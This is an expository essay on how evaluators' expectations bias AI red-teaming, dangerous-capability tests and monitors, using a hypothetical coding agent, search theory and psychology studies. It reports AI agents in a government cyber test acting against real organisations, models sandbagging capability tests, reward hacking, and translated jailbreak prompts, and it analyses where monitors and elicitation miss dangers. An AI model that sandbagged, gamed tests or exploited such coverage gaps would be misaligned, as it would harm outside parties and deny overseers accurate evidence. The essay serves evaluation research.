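# How evaluators' prior beliefs about an AI model bias red-teaming and monitoring coverage

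## What red-teaming, capability tests and monitors do, and where evaluators' beliefs enter

People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour cannot look for everything, so they choose what to look for partly based on what they already believe about the model. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people and organisations over the open internet. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

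The judgement may well have been sound when AISI first made it. But an outdated belief like this can leave a danger untested or unmonitored. So can expectation bias, the tendency to search for, notice and interpret things in line with what one already expects.

### Testing and watching

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The red team may consist of people, other AI models or both. In a small test reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) sent 75 harmful requests in English to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta that anyone can download, then sent machine translations of the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to the English requests, so a team that tested only in English would have found none. The translations produced 35 unsafe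 replies in 375 attempts, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a harmful response) of 9.3%. Another AI model labelled the replies and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones, so some of the 35 may be mistakes, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size (p = 0.0013).

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent works alone over many steps on a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Evaluators need stand-ins like these because they can't let a model cause real harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual routine, in which evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that resemble them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and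 hold back the model if it succeeds.

An evaluator's view of what AI adds depends heavily on which proxy they test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two biology results. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work.

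A monitor is a person, program or second AI model that watches a model's activity for signs of trouble. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several types, including filters on what users type and what models answer, programs that scan the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and people who must approve an action before it goes ahead. What a monitor catches also depends on what its builders had in mind. AISI's general security monitoring detected the agents' odd network traffic only after the fact. A monitor built to follow the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, but AISI did not have one.

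Coverage is the share of a model's possible harmful behaviours and settings that tests or monitors would detect. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the goal as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". A red team's coverage depends on which harms, languages and tactics it tries. A capability evaluation's coverage depends on which routes to harm its tasks represent and how close the test comes to the limit of the model's ability. A monitor covers only the activity it has access to, and within that only the patterns that raise an alert.

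Nobody can calculate coverage as a true percentage, because nobody has a full list of what a model might do. Evaluators instead measure coverage against their own list. Gaikwad calls the resulting shortfall the "threat-model coverage gap" and argues that searching the list faster or more thoroughly will not reveal the entries missing from it. Gaikwad grants that adding entries as incidents come in helps up to a point, but notes that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the reports have some of the same blind spots as the tests. The 75-request exercise shows that a gap exists in one model, but it can't settle whether adding incidents would close it.

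Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) call coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery" in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. If they are right, the beliefs of the people making that decision deserve as much scrutiny as the model.

### What a model can do and what it will do

Evaluators' beliefs about a model include capability beliefs, about what it can do, and propensity beliefs, about what it will do when it has the chance. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally distinguish what a system can do from what it "tends" to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition of capability, under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under that definition, a failed attempt does not establish that the system lacks the capability,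 since the evaluator may have asked badly or the system may not have been "trying" in the relevant sense.

The two also behave differently under measurement, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show. Standard test theory gives the probability of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition between failure and success, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For propensities they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success peaks inside a band. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a system can miss it by being too cautious or too reckless. In their tests, capability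 and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

An evaluator can therefore be right about either a model's abilities or its tendencies and still misjudge the danger. CSIS gives the example of a very able model that has no harmful tendencies of its own but may obediently help a criminal. Such a model is dangerous without being misaligned, which means departing from what its developers and users intended. AISI's incident involved both sorts of belief. One was the old judgement about internet access. The other concerned the models' tendencies. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because, with models trained to behave well, it "was not clear that such instructions were necessary".

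### Scope, effort and interpretation

Either sort of belief can bias the scope of the work (what evaluators test or watch), the effort they put in (how hard they try to bring out an ability, and when they stop) and their interpretation of an ambiguous result or alert. For example, Heron, a hypothetical coding agent, has a predecessor that could find single software flaws but never managed to combine several into a break-in. The evaluators assume that Heron can't do this either, and that it will stick to its assigned tasks, as its predecessor did.

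Evaluators' beliefs first enter when they set an evaluation's scope through a threat model, which states the harms, actors and routes the evaluation assumes. Heron's threat model assumes amateurs who want help with one flaw at a time. The test plan therefore has no multi-stage break-in, and the monitor scans Heron's conversations but not the network connections it opens. The team never considered whether those connections were safe.

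Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and found instructions ranging from an open request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators with enough expertise might anticipate the routes that human criminals would find. They are much more doubtful that evaluators could do this for models acting on their own, which may notice routes that people do not.

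Gaikwad offers a precedent from cryptography. For roughly two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and human procedures that thieves had learned to exploit, while the mathematics was sound and had rarely been attacked.

Effort mostly means elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, time and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Evaluators give up sooner when they expected the model to fail. Suppose someone adds a break-in exercise to Heron's plan for completeness. The team gives Heron a standard prompt, no special tools and five attempts. All five fail, as everyone expected, and the team moves on. If the same people had thought Heron could probably do it, they would have suspected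 their own set-up and spent another week on it.

ARC Evals (2024), the testing group now called METR, warned that evaluators can easily get a misleading result without deliberate work on elicitation, and that even after some work it is unclear whether different circumstances would bring out much stronger abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use methods that "minimize under-elicitation" and that match what potential misusers could achieve, for instance by adjusting computing time, tools, prompts and further training. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, evaluators had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

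Evaluators' beliefs also affect how they interpret results. Suppose that in its fourth attempt, Heron gets through two of the four stages before a tool crashes, and the team logs the attempt as a failure. The team now has five null results (tests that found no problem) and bases on them a rule-out claim that Heron lacks the ability. Months later, a customer's security software flags a strange connection from Heron. The analyst on duty closes the alert as a misconfigured tool because everyone believes that Heron can't break into anything.

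*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a computer system), reports that most testing software silently records an attempt it cannot score, such as a call that returned an error or a half-compliant answer, as a failed attack. If a scorer normally catches a fraction η of real successes, but a fraction u of them cannot be scored, the fraction it catches falls to η(1 − u). For illustration, if η is 0.9 and u is 0.3, the scorer catches 63% of real successes instead of 90%. The formula is a prediction from a model, and nobody has measured the loss this way. Recording unscorable attempts as failures has the same effect as an evaluator presuming that the target is safe.

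Each mistake by Heron's evaluators made the next one easier. The narrow plan made a short test seem more than adequate, the short test produced a clean result, and the clean result gave the analyst a reason to ignore the alert. That result will also give the team a reason to expect little from Heron's successor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same. How much evidence a null result provides also depends on how rare the harm is. Bengio and colleagues write that when a red team identifies no risks, it does not follow that the risks are low.

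Beliefs can also err in the other direction. A team convinced that Heron is a gifted hacker might spend its whole budget testing break-ins and never check whether Heron leaks customers' passwords, or it might mistake a clumsy bug for sabotage. Evaluators still need beliefs, because their time is limited and a correct hunch about where the danger lies is very useful. A good test plan includes tests that could show the hunch is wrong, but Heron's plan had very few.

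### When the model causes the error

A model's behavior can also make a test misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Researchers call such underperformance sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform, and a second team had to identify those models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

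In those cases the model causes the false result, which could mislead even an evaluator with no expectations. Heron, by contrast, did not hide its ability, and a team that expected more of it would have seen that ability even if the model had behaved the same way.

The distinction between an evaluator expecting too little and a model holding back is not sharp. An evaluator who assumes that a model cannot recognise a test holds a belief about its capability, and one who assumes that it would not act on that recognition holds a belief about its propensity. Either belief can become outdated. Low expectations and holding back also look the same from the outside, because each produces a low score that better elicitation might raise. If a second team finds more ability than the first, that alone does not show which of the two caused the first team's lower score.

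### Why the evidence has to come from several places

An ideal experiment would give two matched groups of evaluators the same model, containing dangers the experimenters already know about. It would tell one group that the model is weak and the other that it is strong, then count what each group misses. Few studies come close to this. Feffer and colleagues found that earlier reviews of red-teaming had examined attack methods but not the directions that evaluators receive. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of hidden preferences in language models, gave its automated auditors a hint about the class of behaviour to look for and did not vary it. This was sensible for the study's purpose, but it left untested what the auditors would have missed without the hint or with a wrong one.

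In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied what they gave an automated auditor, an AI model that builds test scenarios for another model. When the auditor could read records of how its target had behaved on earlier tests, scores for reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks) rose in all four pairings of auditor and target. The researchers found no consistent effect on obeying harmful instructions or on giving in to a user who pushes a bad code change.

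In a follow-up, Slater and colleagues replaced the records with a short abstract describing the related test, and most of the rise remained. Much of the effect therefore seems to have come from a better description of the behaviour, and relatively little from knowledge of the particular model. The experiment also had no list of known dangers to check against, so it can show that auditors brought out more of a behaviour but not what share of the dangers they missed.

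Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps, but each has limits. Experimenters can manipulate what people expect in other kinds of search tasks, but the people they study were not testing AI. Repeated tests of one model can show that the first team missed something, though seldom why. Incident reports sometimes record what the evaluators believed, but they are written with hindsight and cover only failures that somebody noticed.

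## Theory: what follows from searching where one expects to find a problem

Theory can show how much a wrong belief would harm an evaluator's search, but not how often evaluators hold wrong beliefs. Most of the mathematics is older than AI. During the Second World War, Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group worked out how to search for something without enough time to look everywhere. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) describes how their results were later used in searches for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain, the sunken submarine *Scorpion* and unexploded ordnance in the Suez Canal. An evaluator with a fixed budget and a list of possible dangers has a similar problem.

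### Dividing forty days between two problems

Suppose the evaluators of Heron, the hypothetical coding agent, have 40 working days to look for two problems. Problem A is that Heron will help an amateur exploit a single software flaw. Problem B is that it can carry out a multi-stage break-in by itself. The evaluators estimate a 50% chance that Heron has problem A and a 2% chance that it has problem B, and they think it could have both or neither.

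If a problem is present, e days of testing find it with probability

d = 1 − exp(−ke),

where k measures how productive the testing is. Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, used a curve of this form. It describes a search in which every hour has the same chance of success, provided that all the earlier hours failed. With k = 0.1, ten days find a problem 63% of the time and twenty days find it 86% of the time, so the second ten days add much less than the first ten.

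To find as many problems as possible on average, the evaluators should spend each day where they are most likely to find one. After e days on a problem with prior probability p, one more day adds roughly pk·exp(−ke) to the expected number of problems found. At the start, a day on A adds 25 times as much as a day on B. This advantage shrinks as the team searches for A and disappears after ln(25)/0.1 days, or about 32. The team should then split the last eight days equally between A and B. A gets about 36 days in total and B gets about 4, so if Heron can carry out break-ins, the team has a 32% chance of finding out.

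The evaluators' plan is the best possible given their beliefs. But suppose better-informed evaluators would have put B at 30%. They would have given B about 17 days and had an 82% chance of finding it. The table compares the two plans with an equal split.

| Plan | Days on A | Days on B | Chance of finding B if present | Average finds if B's right prior is 2% | Average finds if B's right prior is 30% |
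|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if B is at 2% | 36.1 | 3.9 | 32% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Equal split | 20 | 20 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Best if B is at 30% | 22.6 | 17.4 | 82% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The fifth column shows the benefit of using priors. If 50% and 2% are right, the guided plan finds 0.49 problems on average and the equal split finds 0.45. The gain is small, but it grows with the number of candidate problems. With twenty, an equal split would give A two days and find it only 18% of the time. Richardson notes that optimal search typically covers high-probability areas repeatedly, so evaluators who keep returning to familiar dangers aren't necessarily being lazy.

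The last column shows the risk. The equal split yields 0.04 fewer finds if the 2% is right and 0.11 more if the right figure is 30%. It yields more finds whenever B's right prior is above about 10%. An evaluator who is unsure about the 2% might reasonably accept 0.04 fewer finds in case the right figure is higher. The theory doesn't supply the priors, and Richardson listed the lack of systematic methods for building them from conflicting opinions as an unsolved problem.

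These numbers all depend on the curve. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes it as fairly realistic for many military searches but with definite drawbacks elsewhere. AI testing could easily be a case where it fits poorly. If a break-in test takes a week to build, the first four days find nothing, and B's real chance of detection is zero instead of 32%. Other problems turn up with the first prompt anyone tries. The example also assumes that the plan is fixed in advance. A team that could switch to B as soon as it found A would be more likely to find B, but only if A existed.

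### Updating on a null result

Suppose the evaluators find no sign of B. There are two ways this could have happened. Either B is absent, which has probability 1 − p, or B is present and the tests missed it, which has probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd, so the probability that B is present after a null result is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

With p = 0.02 and d = 0.32, the probability of B after testing is 1.4%. If the right prior was 30%, it is 22%. In both cases, the four days of testing multiplied the odds of B by 0.68. An evaluator who reports a 1.4% chance of a break-in ability is mostly repeating the 2% they started with.

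The formula also requires a value for d, which is itself a belief. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, searchers on two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to map where the wreck probably lay, given the failed searches, and the team described this work in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

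For the listening search, Stone and colleagues capped the sensors' reliability at 90%, because manufacturers' and operators' figures tend to be optimistic. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of having survived the crash and allowed for both failing together, which produced d = 0.77. The ships had passed over the wreck without hearing either beacon. When investigators recovered one beacon and connected it to a charged battery, it made no sound, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both had probably failed. The real d was therefore about zero, and the month of silence was no evidence about where the plane was.

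The search still succeeded because 0.77 is less than 1, so the area the ships had covered kept some of its probability. In April 2011 a new sonar search found the wreck there after a week. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh observed that searchers who assumed the area was clear because it had already been searched would not have found the plane. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone agreed that the listening search had covered the spot, and maintained that the analysis needed subjective judgements.

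Stone and colleagues also had to account for aircraft taking almost six days to find any floating debris, which seemed too unlikely if the search had been working properly. They therefore assigned a 70% probability to the search having been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us". Heron's evaluators could make a similar allowance for bad elicitation. If they assume their set-up can reveal A, 36 days without finding it should lower their belief in A from 50% to about 3%. If they allow a 30% chance that the set-up could never have revealed A, their belief should fall only to 24%.

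Evaluators are worse off in one respect than people searching for a missing plane. The plane has to be somewhere, so each failure to find it makes the remaining places more likely and pushes the searchers towards areas they had neglected. Heron's problems are separate, so a clean test for A leaves the probability of B at 2%. The evaluators might even take the clean test as a sign that Heron is generally weak, and lower their estimate for B as well.

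### Zero priors and shared priors

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any d. A positive finding would not raise the probability either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, and the result is still zero. Evaluators who are certain that Heron can't break into anything would have to explain a successful break-in some other way, perhaps as a scoring error or a leaked password. The analyst who dismissed Heron's strange connection as a misconfigured tool reasoned this way.

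Few evaluators would assign a danger a probability of zero, but leaving it off the list has the same effect, and so does a low enough probability. In the forty-day example, the best plan gives B no time once the evaluators put its probability below about 0.9%. They then learn nothing about B from their tests, so their belief about it stays the same however many models they test.

A second team that shares the first team's beliefs does not solve this, because it too will spend about four days on B. If the two teams' chances of success are independent, together they find B 54% of the time, and it takes five such teams to beat the 82% that one team with the right prior would manage. Independence is a generous assumption, since teams that use similar prompts and tools will tend to miss the same things. If every team puts the probability of B below 0.9%, even ten clean reports provide no evidence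 about B. Readers need to know how much time each team spent on each danger to judge how much reassurance clean reports offer.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The forty-day plan can only cover dangers that are already on the list. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives a way to estimate how much a list is missing. Suppose the evaluators run Heron on 200 tasks, sort its failures into types, with at most one type per task, and find that six types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next task produces a new type of failure is the number of types seen once divided by the number of tasks, or 6/200 = 3%.

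If a failure type occurs with probability q on each task, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n tasks is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, Σq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected chance that the next task shows an unseen type is Σq(1 − q)ⁿ, which is almost the same sum. This is why the number of types seen exactly once can be used to estimate roughly how likely the next task is to show a new one.

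With 200 tasks the 3% is a rough figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an older guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate from N samples lies within

1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the truth. For 200 samples and 95% confidence, that margin is 36 percentage points. Getting it down to three points takes about 28,500 samples. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of failures, so the error will often be much smaller, but the evaluators can't be sure of that in advance.

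Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to look for flaws. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compared fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, with each distinct path through the program as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, it was about 0.8 in a million.

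AFL had found no crashes, so any later crash would have counted as a new species. The estimate was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. Böhme shows that testers can estimate such a limit even when a fuzzer finds nothing. Earlier writers on testing had argued that in this case, however long the fuzzer runs, nobody can report any degree of confidence that the program is free of vulnerabilities.

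Böhme notes in a footnote that these claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and mutation rules. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, make the related point that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, and that there is no general way to decide which code is reachable. The estimate can also be wrong within the search space, because fuzzers like AFL use what they have found to choose what to try next. Ten minutes into the run, when 70.5% of program statements were covered, Böhme's extrapolation put the share at 71.7% five minutes later. The actual share was 83.3%. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias and note that the chance of finding a specific error increases as the fuzzing goes on.

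AI evaluators usually choose where their samples come from, partly based on what they expect. If all 200 of Heron's tasks are ordinary coding requests, the 3% applies only to ordinary coding requests. Suppose 10% of Heron's real work will be of other kinds. Then the chance of an unseen type of failure on the next real task could be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%, and the 200 tasks cannot narrow this range. If the evaluators keep running similar tasks, they will again see failure types they had seen only once, and the estimate will fall towards zero even though they have learned nothing about the rest of Heron's behaviour.

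*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. Developers tend to check results as they arrive and stop when they seem good enough, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. Li and colleagues constructed a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. They tested it by repeatedly sampling from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 types with a language model's help. The chance of meeting an unseen type began at around 15%, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it had fallen below 10%.

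Their method lets testers sample some tasks more heavily than others, as long as they know how the test mix differs from real use. Each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the frequency of task x in deployment and Q(x) is its frequency in testing. This ratio must stay below a fixed limit. If users bring a task that testers never try, Q(x) is zero and no weighting can make up for it, which leaves the evaluators in the same position as evaluators with a prior of zero. They may not know that the task exists.

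The way Li and colleagues labelled failures is also a small example of looking where one expects to find something. An automated scorer had already rated each session's success, and the language model looked for concrete failures only in sessions that scored below 70, with the rest counted as free of failures. If an agent did its job well but quietly deleted a customer's files, the data might not show it. That matters little for comparing statistical methods, which was the purpose of the experiment, but it would matter a lot to a developer who copied the procedure. Li and colleagues also point out that their limit ignores how severe a failure is, and that no sampling method can cap the expected harm from events too rare to appear in the sample.

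The result also depends on how finely the evaluators divide situations into categories. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a machine-learning system's real use falls in situations with fewer than five examples in the data. The estimate was about 95% both for wearable activity trackers and for a set of 275 hospital admissions. But in one of the tracker datasets, splitting 14 activities by sensor angle and intensity of movement produced 78 situations and a larger blind spot, and the 95% figure came from an even finer division. The high hospital figure is unsurprising, because only 275 admissions were spread over many diagnoses. Broad categories have the opposite effect. A team whose threat model has a single category called "hacking" will soon have seen that category many times, and the estimate will suggest that little is left to discover.

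### The assumptions behind a rule-out claim

According to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify*, a rule-out claim about an existing model rests on three assumptions: the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task it represents, and the elicitation was adequate. In the search model, the first assumption is that B is on the list, and the other two are that d is as high as the evaluators think.

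In their sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that fails a test might still pass with more training, better tools or a new way of prompting, and nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it could be. They conclude that failing to elicit an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

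The search model supports a weaker version of this. A null result multiplies the odds by 1 − d, so if d is 0.97, the odds fall by a factor of about 33, which most people would call strong evidence. But the evaluators can't determine d from the test itself. The ships listening for Flight 447 had good sensors and a sensible route, yet their d was close to zero for a reason nobody on board could have noticed.

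Barnett and Thiergart distinguish human misuse from models acting on their own, which also matters here. They accept that a team with better access and more skill than human attackers could in principle bring out every ability the attackers could, although they think current evaluations fall well short of this. A model acting on its own might use an ability that no human knows how to bring out, and there is no obvious way to estimate d for such an ability.

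### Whether evaluators would notice a precursor in time

Developers also want to know whether the next model will be safe to build. They usually test the current model for precursor abilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. If the model lacks them, developers infer that they can scale up a bit further before testing again. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly included a safety buffer of this kind, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that OpenAI's relied on one implicitly.

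*Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind such forecasts. Some, such as a complete list of threats, valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation, are also made when testing existing models, but here they apply to precursors or to a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable, including better data, better algorithms and more computing power, and use this to forecast accurately. The forecasts depend most on the two remaining assumptions. The dangerous ability must require the precursor, and the gap between them must be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart think neither can be justified at present, because a single improvement could produce both abilities at once, or the dangerous one could arrive between two scheduled tests.

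Suppose, though, that both assumptions hold: the precursor appears on schedule, and Heron's developer tests three successive models before the dangerous ability arrives. The evaluators still have to find the precursor, and how long they search depends on how likely they think it is. If they give it a 2% probability and a more familiar problem 50%, they spend about four days per model looking for it. Over three models, that gives them a 69% chance of at least one warning.

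That calculation assumes that the evaluators reset their beliefs for each model. Suppose they instead lower their belief in the precursor after each clean result and carry it over to the next model, while their belief in the familiar problem returns to 50% every time. The precursor then gets four days of testing, then two, then one, and the chance of a warning drops to 50%. Carrying the belief over would be reasonable if the models all had the same abilities, but developers build successors to be more capable. So evaluators can get too little warning even when the gap between precursor and danger is wide, if each clean result reduces the effort they put into the next test.

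Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. In their model, danger rises along a scale from 0 to 10, and evaluators want to know when it passes 5. The chance of missing the crossing falls exponentially with the total sensitivity of the tests above that level. With a modest sensitivity of 0.5 per unit from 5 to 10, the chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 per unit above level 6, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. Bova and colleagues chose these values for illustration, and the model leaves out false alarms and puts every kind of danger on one scale.

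In the example from Bova and colleagues, sensitivity drops, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. Evaluators who believed that models were nowhere near level 6 would end up with the same tests. Putting all effort into the hardest tests doesn't work well either, because evaluators then lose track of how quickly models are approaching the threshold. They recommend a balance between tests close to the current estimate and tests well above it. They also describe how evaluators under a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, in which case a sensitive test helps very little.

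Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so the rule would probably stop a lot of frontier development if regulators applied it literally. Disclosure is useful even to people who reject the rest of the proposal. If Heron's evaluators publish only their conclusion that a break-in ability is 1.4% likely, outsiders can do little with it. If they also publish the four days and their reasons for setting d at 0.32, anyone who thinks 30% was the right starting point can calculate that the answer should have been 22%.

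## Experiments on human searchers, testers and assessors

In the forty-day example, Heron's evaluators held a wrong belief but acted on it perfectly. Real people make further mistakes when they search, and psychologists have measured some of these in students, car mechanics, software testers, radiologists and fingerprint examiners. The more closely the task in a study resembles an evaluator's, the more its results apply to AI evaluation.

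### Choosing what to test

Evaluators usually work from a list of dangers, and careful ones add an entry for anything else. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice gaps in such a list. They gave students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) plus one for all other problems. 93 students saw the full tree and estimated the share of failures each branch caused. Groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

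Students who accounted for the missing branches would have moved those branches' whole share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much the students actually moved, along with results from professional mechanics.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the cut tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
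| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students in one group moved 16% of the removed branches' share to "all other problems", and those in the other group moved 28%. Both groups spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a repeat of the study, people shown a fault tree with branches removed also gave a lower estimate of the chance that a car would fail to start. This is probably the more worrying result for evaluators, because a shorter threat model could make them think the AI model is safer overall.

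The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, but according to the table they moved 41% of the missing share, noticeably more than lay people did. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the cut one, so the difference could be due to chance.

People may also have had reasons for giving "other" so little. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability is how easily people think of causes that nobody has listed. Ambiguity arises when people are unsure which heading a cause belongs under, so they might count a bad starter motor as a battery problem. Credibility concerns trust in the diagram, since a student could reasonably assume that whoever drew it had included the important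 causes. An evaluator who inherits a threat model from a respected colleague might make the same assumption.

The students worked alone in one sitting and had no particular reason to look for gaps, whereas an evaluation team may debate its threat model for weeks. But people made too little allowance even for a flat battery, which every driver has heard of, and evaluators have to allow for dangers that nobody has seen yet.

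People also misjudge how common familiar dangers are. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated the annual deaths from 41 causes in the United States. They thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths that two newspapers had reported, and more strongly after the researchers controlled for the real frequencies. Slovic and colleagues note that newspapers may be following their readers' concerns, so the correlation doesn't prove that coverage caused the errors. Evaluators who take their priors from well-publicised AI incidents may make similar errors.

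In a follow-up, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 50 to 1, they should have been wrong about 2% of the time, but were wrong 32% of the time. This is nearly the same gap as between the 2% and the 30% in the Heron example. Another group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, was wrong on 17% of the answers to which it gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. Evaluators who work with probabilities every day might do better, but the experiment suggests that a stated 2% doesn't justify allotting only four days to a danger.

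### Testing where one expects to be right

People tend to test a hypothesis where they expect it to hold. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who guesses "goes up by two" and tries only sets like 6, 8, 10 and 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" every time and won't find out that 1, 2, 50 also fits.

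Six students got the rule right the first time they announced one, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before answering. The 22 had tried fewer than four, mostly sets that fitted their own guess. When Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they proposed still fitted that rule more than half the time.

Psychologists often cite this experiment as evidence of confirmation bias, a term that largely overlaps with expectation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call the students' method positive testing and argue that it is often a sensible way to find mistakes. It fails in Wason's task because every sequence that fits the students' guess also fits the true rule. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "goes up by two" could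 have discovered the mistake only through a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5, which fits the guess but not the rule.

Klayman and Ha also show that positive tests are more likely to expose an error when the thing being predicted is rare. Suppose a tester predicts danger in about the right share of situations, p, though not always in the right ones. Then

z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − p)/p,

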